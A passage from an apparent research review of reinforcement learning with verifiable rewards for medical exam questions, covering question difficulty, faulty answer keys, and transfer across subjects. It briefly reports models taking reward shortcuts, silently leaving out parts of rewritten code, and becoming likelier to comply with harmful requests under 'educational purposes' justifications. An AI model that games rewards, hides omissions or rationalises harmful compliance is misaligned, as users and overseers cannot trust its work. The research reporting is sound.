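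The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one. Before the penalty, it usually checked every word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy was 84%, and in half of the failures it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and missed the mistake. When rewriting code, the most compressed version of the model often left out parts that needed no changes, with no sign in its reasoning that it had decided to.

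The models in these tests were trained on mathematics, so training on option letters could have different effects. Even the strongest penalty left about 15% of the original text. If responses shrink to almost nothing, as they did in the audio run, they contain no reasoning that could disclose a hint.

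## Which questions teach the model most

Only questions that the model gets right some of the time produce an update, so the choice of training questions should matter. Liu and colleagues tested this while building AlphaMed, their medical version of Llama-3.1. They trained it on exam questions with a reward of 1 or 0, and gave it no reasoning texts to imitate. Before training the final 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, they trained a series of 8-billion-parameter models on question sets that differed in source, size and difficulty.

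### Grading difficulty with five attempts

The questions came from MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, which is based on Indian medical entrance exams. To grade difficulty, Liu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model answer every question five times before training, reasoning step by step as instructed. Level L1 contains the questions it got right all five times, and L6 contains those it never got right.

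| Level | Right answers out of 5 | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 1,970 (19%) | 63,292 (35%) | 97,790 (46%) |
| L2 | 4 | 1,471 (14%) | 25,736 (14%) | 41,604 (20%) |
| L3 | 3 | 934 (9%) | 14,498 (8%) | 18,596 (9%) |
| L4 | 2 | 697 (7%) | 9,922 (5%) | 10,759 (5%) |
| L5 | 1 | 713 (7%) | 10,088 (6%) | 9,217 (4%) |
| L6 | 0 | 4,393 (43%) | 59,286 (32%) | 33,303 (16%) |

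Guessing makes these levels harder to tell apart. A model that guesses at random among four options gets at least one of five attempts right about 76% of the time, so most questions it knows nothing about would fall outside L6.

However, guessing can't explain why L6 is so large. A model that guesses gets exactly one attempt right about 40% of the time and none right about 24% of the time, so guessing should put more questions in L5 than in L6. Even if all 713 MedQA questions in L5 were guesses, guessing would account for only about 430 of the 4,393 questions in L6. Most of the others are probably questions where the model chose the same wrong option every time, or where the question or the grading was faulty.

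Some questions in L6 may not be hard at all, because the grading may have marked correct answers as wrong. The MedQA counts imply an average accuracy of 41%, but the same model scored 58.7% on MedQA's test questions, which come from the same kind of exam. Responses that ran out of space or left the answer outside the box would count as wrong.

### How far 1,200 questions went

For a pilot study, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,200 questions by taking 200 from each level of one collection. They did the same for the other two collections and trained a separate model on each set. The gains over the untrained model reached 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 points on MedXpertQA, the hardest of their six tests.

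The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on more than 19,000 questions, gained 17.5 and 9.1 points on the same two tests, so the pilot had already achieved most of the improvement. A pilot run of 300 steps, with 64 questions per step, goes through its question set 16 times, while the final run uses each question about once.

The 1,200 questions are unlikely to have taught the model much new medicine. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the trained model reasoned before answering and the untrained one often didn't. Liu and colleagues mark the models they tested with a step-by-step prompt, and the untrained Llama model isn't marked.

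Such a prompt can make a large difference. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) raised the same Llama model's score from 44.4% to 51.6% across 11 biomedical tests just by asking it to reason first. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) saw a larger effect with Qwen2.5-7B on four medical tests. It scored 13.4% with a plain prompt, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the grader often found no usable answer. A reasoning prompt raised this to 31.2%, and reinforcement learning on AlphaMed's training questions raised it to 39.3%. Doubling the passes through those questions added only 0.6 points.

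Liu and colleagues also report that the trained models began to write "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, although the reward depended only on the answer letter. They call this emergent reasoning, but training probably made an existing behaviour more common, since the untrained model could already reason in steps when asked, as the difficulty grading required.

The steps aren't always sound either. In one of the paper's examples, a three-year-old boy has a barking cough, and the question asks what an X-ray is likely to show. The model correctly diagnoses croup and chooses the "steeple sign". But it describes the "thumbprint sign" as a rare finding in croup, though doctors associate it with a different disease, epiglottitis. It also says the steeple sign appears on a side view, when it actually appears on a front view.

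### Why the PubMedQA questions stopped teaching

The three pilot sets had the same size and mix of difficulty levels, but they didn't work equally well. Liu and colleagues then doubled each set to 2,400 questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tests, on which the untrained model averaged 50.8%.

| Source of the training questions | 1,200 questions | 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|
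| MedQA | 58.96 | 59.88 |
| MedMCQA | 57.41 | 58.76 |
| PubMedQA | 55.71 | 55.58 |

To find out why, they tracked the *effective query ratio*, the share of questions in a batch that produce an update:

$$1 - \frac{\text{questions answered all right} + \text{questions answered all wrong}}{\text{questions in the batch}}.$$

With PubMedQA questions, this ratio fell quickly. The reward started higher than with the other two sets, climbed fast and levelled off after about 20 steps, whereas with the others it kept improving throughout the run.

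Twenty steps cover 1,280 questions, about one pass through the set. The model had seen hardly any questions twice, so it must have learned something the questions have in common rather than memorised individual answers.

The most likely candidate is the word "yes". *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) created these training questions automatically from paper titles that state a finding. Each question was labelled "no" if the title contained a negation and "yes" otherwise, which made 92.8% of the answers "yes" and 7.2% "no". Sampling equally from the six levels changes that mix, but even if the "no" questions were concentrated in the two smallest levels, about 74% of the pilot set would still have the answer "yes".

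A model that always answers "yes" gets every response right on most of these questions and every response wrong on the rest, so none of the questions produces an update. This would explain the falling ratio, the early plateau, and why more questions of the same kind didn't help.

Liu and colleagues offer a broader explanation: the collections differ in how informative their questions are. MedQA questions are the longest and worked best, followed by MedMCQA and then PubMedQA, so they recommend question length as a practical proxy for informativeness.

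Three collections are too few to support this. They also differ in who wrote the questions, how reliable the labels are and how many options each question has. PubMedQA's training questions have only two possible answers in practice, and Guo and colleagues found that training on two options worked worse for Llama than training on four or more. The order by length also depends on what counts as the question. PubMedQA questions average 16 words, but the accompanying research abstracts average 238.

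Thapa and colleagues provide a better test, although they studied reasoning rather than length. They trained a classifier to separate questions that need reasoning from those that mainly need recall, and it matched expert labels 81% of the time. Using word count alone matched them 72% of the time, so longer questions tend to involve more reasoning.

They then built three sets of 7,627 questions that two untrained models answered correctly no more than half the time. One set contained reasoning questions, another recall questions, and the third a random selection. They started from a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts and scored 56.1%. After GRPO, it scored 58.8% with the reasoning questions, 58.2% with the recall questions and 58.1% with the random ones. The margin of error on such scores is about 0.9 points. With difficulty held roughly equal, the type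 of question made little difference, which makes it doubtful that length itself matters much.

Question quality can still matter when difficulty is equal. *CasePlay* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model had generated from medical case reports and that the model being trained got right half the time. On a scale from 0 to 1 for combining clues, depth of reasoning and quality of the options, 31.3% of these questions scored 0.6 or lower, although all of them should be ideal by the usual measure, since almost every group of responses contains both right and wrong ones.

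Training on a random selection of these questions raised the average over seven tests from 63.1% to 63.5%, while training on only the better ones raised it to 64.3%. Responses became about 20% shorter with the random selection and 30% longer with the better questions. The difference in accuracy is small, and a model judged the questions' quality. Still, this comparison supports the general idea behind informativeness better than question length does, because the two sets were matched for difficulty.

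Liu and colleagues also combined their sets. Adding MedMCQA questions to the MedQA set raised the average, but then adding PubMedQA questions lowered it. They attribute this to diversity, but the combined sets were also larger, so the gain could come from the number of questions alone.

### Easy, medium and hard questions

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty in two ways. First, they trained one model on L1 questions alone, another on L1 and L2, and so on up to all six difficulty levels. On MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, scores rose as the training set grew to include L4, then fell with the addition of L5 and L6. Scores on the medical parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA showed no clear trend. They rose steadily only on MedXpertQA.

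These sets grew as they became harder, so size and difficulty changed together. The second comparison avoids this by training separately on easy (L1 and L2), medium (L3 and L4) and hard (L5 and L6) questions. Training on hard questions gave the best result on MedXpertQA, but worse results on the other tests than training on easy or medium questions.

Training on L1 questions alone was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA, even though that model had learned from GPT-4o's reasoning texts before its own reinforcement learning. This is surprising because the model being trained had answered every L1 question correctly in all five attempts, so these questions should produce few updates. However, five correct answers don't establish that the model will always be right. A question with a true success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of landing in L1, and a 57% chance of producing both right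 and wrong responses in a group of 8. Similarly, a question with a true success rate of 20% lands in L6 about a third of the time, although 83% of its groups would be mixed.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how unstable such grades are by grading the same mathematics problems twice with the same small Qwen model and comparing the two lists of hard problems. Using a model of the sampling error, they predicted that only 63% of the problems on either list would appear on both with 8 attempts per problem, and 73% with 16. Of 218 problems set aside because they had earned no reward during training, the Qwen model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

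Poor grading may do little harm, though. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of removing hard problems, one of which discarded more than five times as much usable training signal as the other. The resulting models differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size.

### When the answer key is wrong

A question can also end up in L6 because the model is right and the answer key is wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found a question in another medical collection that asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key gives the ninth, but the correct answer is the fifth, which was also an option. A model that knows this would be marked wrong on all five attempts.

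MedQA has faults of its own. A physician working with Warner and colleagues found a question that refers to a missing summary. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians reviewed 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the key. When the clinicians also disagreed with the key, it was often impossible to tell whether the question was just difficult, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed.

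During training, a wrong key does no harm as long as the model keeps giving the correct answer, because every response gets a reward of 0. But if one response in a group of 8 chooses the ninth nerve, the answer marked correct in the key, GRPO strongly reinforces that response and discourages the seven correct ones.

A wrong answer key is worse than random reward errors, which Rad and colleagues found mostly slow learning. The key gives the same wrong reward every time the question comes up, so more samples don't average the error out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar point about real datasets, whose errors tend to be systematic.

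Checking the keys requires experts. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), US primary care physicians answered MedQA test questions, then saw the key and could revise their answers. If a physician's final answer still did not include the key's answer, the question counted as a possible label error. Checking only L6 this way would take less work than checking a whole collection, and wrong keys should be most common there.

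### What later work says about difficulty

Most later studies of difficulty use mathematics, where answers are harder to guess. They generally find that training only on hard questions is a bad idea. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each group. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set.

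The same study trained models on single problems, ten from each group. The hard problems varied widely in their effects, and some left the model worse than before training. Training on the harmful ones often rewarded a shortcut, such as answering "40" to a geometry problem without any working. Lucky guesses are much more common when there are answer options, so the risk is probably greater with multiple-choice exam questions.

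*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that leaving the two hardest of five difficulty levels out of training could improve performance on those levels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% on the hardest problems when trained without the two levels and 12.5% when trained with them. The benefit was less consistent for a 3-billion-parameter model, which did better on the second-hardest level but lost about 5 points on the easiest.

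AlphaMed's gain on MedXpertQA is the main evidence for hard questions. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues graded each question's difficulty once, before training, but a question that is too hard at the start can become useful as the model improves. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports that easier questions helped more early in training and harder questions helped more after progress had stalled. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving from medium to somewhat harder questions improved results in three repeated runs, but moving to even harder questions made them worse.

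This suggests reassessing the difficulty of questions during training and gradually moving to harder ones. Developers of medical models already select questions by success rate. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), for example, favours cases that its model gets right 60% to 80% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. At 80%, a group of 8 responses still contains both right and wrong answers about 83% of the time, and most of the rewarded responses are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

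### The final AlphaMed models

Liu and colleagues' final training set contained all of MedQA and 1,600 MedMCQA questions from each level, but nothing from PubMedQA. About 42% of the questions were from L5 and L6. The table shows accuracy on the four tests they treat as out-of-distribution. It includes HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1, which was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for comparison.

| Model | PubMedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical | GPQA, medical | MedXpertQA |
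|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 75.21 | 58.74 | 42.73 | 13.02 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 79.20 | 63.71 | 55.38 | 16.84 |
| m1-7B | 75.80 | 65.86 | 53.08 | 19.81 |
| AlphaMed 8B | 80.40 | 66.67 | 58.44 | 22.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 78.52 | 74.50 | 55.73 | 21.32 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 80.60 | 76.09 | 66.67 | 26.36 |
| m1-32B | 77.60 | 77.94 | 66.67 | 25.53 |
| AlphaMed 70B | 80.90 | 79.56 | 77.46 | 32.56 |

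AlphaMed leads on every test at both sizes. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues used the same six tests to decide which questions to train on, but later comparisons support the ranking. On MedXpertQA, *CasePlay* measured 21.4% for the 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed and 15.4% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. *G3PO* (2026) also found AlphaMed the best of the specialised medical models it tested.

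The case for skipping reasoning texts altogether is less clear. When Thapa and colleagues trained Llama by reinforcement learning alone, it reached 54.3%, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone and 58.8% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A newer starting model can also matter more than the choice of questions. In *CasePlay*'s tests, Qwen3-8B scored 83.6% on MedQA after a small amount of SFT, while AlphaMed scored 76.2%.

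All six of AlphaMed's tests are multiple-choice, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The training questions have four options, while those in MedXpertQA have ten. Given the mismatch effect that Guo and colleagues found, AlphaMed might have done better on MedXpertQA if its training questions had offered more options.

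## Whether the gains carry over to other subjects

AlphaMed's wider tests used unfamiliar exams, but these were all medical, as were the health questions on which Zhang and colleagues' model led by 8 points. A stricter test is to train a model in one field and test it in another. Two studies have done this, training only on multiple-choice questions. There is much more work on RLVR with mathematics and code, but its results conflict, partly because a model's score in a new subject can jump when it merely learns to present its answers properly.

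### One training set at a time

Akter and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on six collections of questions. Each run lasted 250 steps, with 128 questions per step and 8 responses to each.

Two of the collections, the training split of MMLU and CrossThink-QA, were multiple-choice. The MMLU split consists of questions from other multiple-choice tests. Language models wrote the CrossThink-QA questions from lists of topics and from textbooks. The questions written from topic lists had no answer key, so DeepSeek-R1 answered each one several times and its most common answer became the key. Of the four open-ended collections, Natural Reasoning covers many subjects and the other three contain mathematics.

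| Training set | Form | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SuperGPQA | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.2 | 45.0 | 31.8 | 25.4 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 44.8 |
| MMLU | Options | 69.8 | 38.5 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 34.8 |
| CrossThink-QA | Options | 70.5 | 52.4 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 54.2 | 35.0 | 45.7 |
| Natural Reasoning | Open | 68.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 22.4 | 68.6 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
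| NuminaMath | Open | 72.9 | 52.1 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 76.2 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| CrossThink-Math | Open | 54.0 | 28.1 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| MATH | Open | 63.3 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

(Accuracy in %. AMC23 has 40 competition problems, so each is worth 2.5 points. The average includes a seventh test, the exam collection AGIEval.)

Training on MMLU cut the MATH-500 score by more than half, and the model then solved 2 of the 40 AMC problems. Training on CrossThink-QA, which also consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, raised the MATH-500 score by about 6 points and the MMLU-Pro score by more than 7. Training on NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems, raised the MMLU-Pro score almost as much and gave by far the best average. The subject of the training questions is therefore a poor predictor of which scores improve.

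### Why MMLU training hurt mathematics

Akter and colleagues do not investigate the collapse. They conclude only that raw MMLU questions are not enough for generalisation, and the response lengths they publish are for later models trained on mixtures.

The answer format is a likely cause. For 250 steps the model earned rewards only by naming an option, and it may have kept doing so on problems that had none. The mathematics runs seem to have failed in the opposite way. After training on CrossThink-Math, the model scored 18.7% on GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Forgetting science would not push a score below guessing, so many of its answers were probably in a format the grader rejected. Training on three of the four open-ended sets also lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 13 points. NuminaMath was the exception, perhaps because some competition problems come with options.

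The results would also fit a model that had learned to answer with little working. Many exam questions test recall, and if a model stops writing out steps, its scores would fall most in mathematics. The 2-point gain on SuperGPQA is consistent with this, since it suggests the model had not become worse at everything.

Permanent loss of mathematical skill seems less likely, because the model reached 72.2% on MATH-500 in a later run that drew half its questions from CrossThink-QA, a quarter from MMLU and a quarter from Natural Reasoning. However, the open-ended questions in Natural Reasoning might have kept the skill in use.

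The drop on MMLU needs another explanation, because its questions come with answer options. MMLU scores fell in all six runs, so the cause may have little to do with training on MMLU questions. The experiments show that multiple-choice training doesn't always damage mathematics and that a successful training mixture can include MMLU questions. Reading a few dozen of the failed mathematics responses would probably answer the remaining questions.

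### Mixing subjects

Akter and colleagues then trained on mixtures of the collections in different proportions, apparently for 650 steps per run. "General" below means the two multiple-choice sets and Natural Reasoning.

| Training mixture | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| General only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
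| Two parts mathematics, one part general | 51.7 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| Two parts general, one part mathematics | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| Two parts multiple-choice, one part open-ended | 52.0 | 69.0 | 56.9 |
| Two parts open-ended, one part multiple-choice | 52.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 |

The mixture with two parts general questions to one part mathematics did best, scoring 13.4 points above the untrained model. It beat training on mathematics alone by only 0.3 points over all seven tests. The paper's headline figure of 1.61 points covers only the five general tests. On the two mathematics tests, the mixture scored 3 points lower than mathematics alone, mostly because of two AMC problems.

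The benefit is clearer in individual subjects. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on the mixture answered about 21% more law questions and 13% more business questions correctly than the one trained only on mathematics. In a shorter experiment with Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model of a different design, scores on general tests were also 1.9 points higher with the mixture, but mathematics scores fell by 3 to 4 points.

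Training on general questions alone did worse on the general tests than training on mathematics alone. Akter and colleagues infer that general reasoning needs mathematics in the training data. However, the general-only run required the model to reproduce the letter and text of the chosen option, and gave no reward for a right choice worded slightly differently. When they asked for the letter alone, the average on the general tests rose from 49.2% to 51.0%, almost level with mathematics-only training. An overly strict reward may therefore explain much of the apparent need for mathematics.

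The model trained on the best mixture also used 28% fewer tokens in its correct responses than the model trained only on mathematics. Its response length varied more by subject, averaging 385 tokens on general questions and 622 on mathematics, compared with 639 and 731 for the mathematics-only model.

In another comparison, Akter and colleagues removed the options from all the training questions, dropping those that made no sense without them. The average score rose by 1.21 points, which they attribute to the loss of lucky guesses. However, four tests improved while three got slightly worse, and more than half of the gain came from two more correct answers on AMC problems. A safer conclusion is that training without options did not harm performance on tests that have them.

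### Science questions as the only training

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-4B on 5,000 questions from one field at a time, going through each set 15 times. The science set contained only multiple-choice questions. The logic set contained puzzles about who is lying, and the puzzle set contained 36 other kinds of task.

| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
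|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, multiple-choice | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

(Accuracy in % at the first and last training step.)

Training on the science questions raised the MATH-500 score by almost 21 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did. This is the strongest result for transfer from multiple-choice training to a subject tested without answer options. It also shows that MMLU's effect on mathematics was not typical.

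But the logic questions raised MATH-500 by 24 points and the puzzles by 18, so most of the gain depends little on the subject of the training questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training and that practising any kind of reasoning helps it use what it learned. Learning to finish a response and present its answer correctly probably also helped. On GPQA, the model started at about 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and it was still below 25% after mathematics training. More than half of the science run's 27-point gain only brought the model up to the guessing rate.

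Science training barely improved scores on logic and puzzle tests. These tests also require a particular answer format, so one would expect larger gains if learning to format answers were enough to raise scores. Models seem to need practice on logic and puzzles specifically.

The order of subjects mattered too. In a separate set of results, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on MATH-500 and 40.8% on GPQA. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training had brought GPQA back down to the guessing rate. Training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic gave 80.4% on MATH-500, 40.0% on GPQA and 95.4% on logic. The GPQA score was 1.7 points higher than after training on science alone, and the logic score was 7.2 points higher than after training on logic alone.

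### Evidence from RLVR in general

In most research on transfer, the training questions have no answer options. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their base models on 16 tests covering mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" fields such as medicine, law and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

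These averages are hard to interpret because they weight each test by its number of problems, so one large test can dominate. A 7-billion-parameter coding model appears to lose 23 points outside code, although it went from 11% to 80% on school word problems. Most of the loss must come from LegalBench, a large set of legal tasks, where it fell from 62% to 18%. Answer format is also a problem. Another coding model went from 5% to 40% on MedQA after reinforcement learning, and it can't have learned that much medicine from programming.

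Hu and colleagues' second study is better controlled. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and trained it further with GRPO on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. The knowledge questions came from Su and colleagues' multi-subject collection and were probably not multiple-choice, since the model was rewarded for matching a reference answer.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | MedQA | PubMedQA | LegalBench | FinBench |
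|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 74.7 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 26.1 | 61.6 | 58.6 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 78.9 | 87.1 | 68.9 | 23.3 | 63.6 | 58.5 | 44.7 |
| Code | 70.0 | 84.7 | 53.0 | 22.2 | 66.2 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| Knowledge | 75.7 | 85.2 | 59.1 | 22.1 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics improved code scores, but neither mathematics nor code training improved overall scores on the knowledge tests. Training on knowledge questions produced a small but statistically significant gain in mathematics and lowered scores on the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues think this is because mathematics and code use similar reasoning steps, whereas law, medicine and finance have little in common even with each other.

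A simpler explanation is that the model scored close to guessing on MedQA before training, so it may have known too little medicine for better reasoning to help. When Hu and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the same mathematics training, its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Some of that gain must come from better formatting, since the model started below the guessing rate, but its final score is far above that rate. They still count this model as further evidence of weak transfer because its average gain outside mathematics was only 1.4 points.

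Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a pattern closer to that of Yang and colleagues. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on 3,000 problems from each field. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only after training on the same kind of problem.

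Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out formatting as the cause. They continued each run until its scores levelled off, and the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start, showed the same pattern. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning in any field can bring out skills that were common in pre-training, while less familiar skills have to be learned directly. Their science questions often had open-ended answers, which another model judged, so this result doesn't show how training on option letters would affect other subjects.

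They also found that removing questions of unsuitable difficulty improved results in the field used for training but reduced transfer to other fields. Akter and colleagues found no such reduction when they kept only questions that a smaller model had answered wrongly. Their 32-billion-parameter model improved on all seven tests, though its training data already covered many subjects.

### How much transfer remains once the format is right

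The best estimates come from models that could already format their answers. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that before RLVR, fewer than 2% of its model's MATH-500 responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer. RLVR on mathematics raised MATH-500 accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%, and RLVR on web questions raised it to 77.6%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to 19.6% with mathematics training and 21.6% with web questions. Training on the web questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, by nearly 26 points, even though almost none of the questions involved programming. The error analysis did not cover HumanEval, so better formatting may account for part of that gain.

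*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on GSM8K rose from 83% to 88%, although it already formatted its answers correctly before training. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought no improvement. GSM8K also tests mathematics, but its task is quite different from finding counterexamples.

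A gain of 5 or 6 points on mathematics tests therefore seems realistic from transfer of reasoning alone. When a base model gains 20 points, some of the gain probably comes from learning to answer properly.

Researchers also disagree about whether mathematics is good preparation for other subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks it best for transfer among four training fields, although the ranking is based on mathematical guarantees of performance, not measured accuracy. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares how training on different fields changes a model's weights. Mathematics and code each changed the weights in directions that opposed those of almost every other field, and they opposed each other most strongly. The paper suggests this happened because the Qwen3 models it studied were already so well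 trained in both that further training mainly improved specialised skills. If so, the value of mathematics as training material depends on how much mathematics the model has already been trained on.

### Whether reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation

Much of the interest in RLVR comes from the idea that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) introduced with experiments on synthetic tasks. Zhang and colleagues' comparison was not fair, because it did not let both models learn to reason.

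Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning, using the base model Qwen3-14B and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

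| Test | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

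Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both greatly improved scores in mathematics and science. They differed most clearly on four tests that need little reasoning, including IFEval and CoQA, where SFT lowered the average score from 45.7% to 21.1% and reinforcement learning raised it from 45.7% to 53.2%. The gain on medical questions was small, at 2.6 points.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model's word choices. On a request for a resignation email, reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens and SFT changed the ranking of 158. In ordinary writing tasks, the SFT model now used many words from its mathematics training, such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

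*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that much of this apparent failure comes from stopping training too early. Using the same base model and teacher, the researchers first reproduced the weak transfer with a single pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions. With further training, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above their starting level. The table compares three schedules that each made 640 updates to the weights.

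| Test | Untrained | 20,000 solutions once | 2,500 solutions 8 times | 20,000 solutions 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| GPQA | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

The first two schedules processed the same number of solutions, so repetition itself helped. It added 13 points on GPQA but only 2 on MATH-500. A researcher looking only at mathematics scores could easily stop training before the wider gains appeared.

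The quality of the solutions mattered as well. Training on short, human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems lowered the model's score on GPQA to 38.4% and on LiveCodeBench to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number, raised its GPQA score to 53.0%. Countdown involves no science, so the model must have learned a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and going back.

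Transfer also depended on the model's strength. With identical data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing long responses. Many studies of medical multiple-choice training use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so some of their failures to generalise could be due to the models' small size.

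Some of the wider transfer was unwanted. The same long solutions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes".

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. SFT also trained on solutions from a stronger model, while GRPO used only the answers.

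Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared GRPO and SFT on equal amounts of data. In a typical comparison, SFT uses one correct solution per problem, while GRPO uses eight responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, and for SFT they used the same number of responses, about 138,000, including 98,000 with wrong answers. Outside mathematics, SFT did about as well as GRPO, and slightly better when a tenth of the responses came from a stronger model.

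This is weaker support for SFT than it sounds, because most of those responses came from the model that GRPO had already trained. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on the general gains of reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning still has to come first.

Formatting also makes Hou and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Their model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before training and 45.7% after GRPO, but Akter and colleagues measured 45.0% for the same model before training. Some of Hou and colleagues' SFT models scored about 1% on this test, far below what guessing would give. GRPO raised their average score on twelve general tests by 10 points, and about 8 of those points came from three tests, including MMLU-Pro.

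The simple rule therefore doesn't hold. Reinforcement learning does seem less likely than a short round of SFT to disturb unrelated abilities. We don't yet know whether it teaches more transferable reasoning. Settling that would require studies that match the data, the computation and the strength of the teacher all at once.

### Which directions have support

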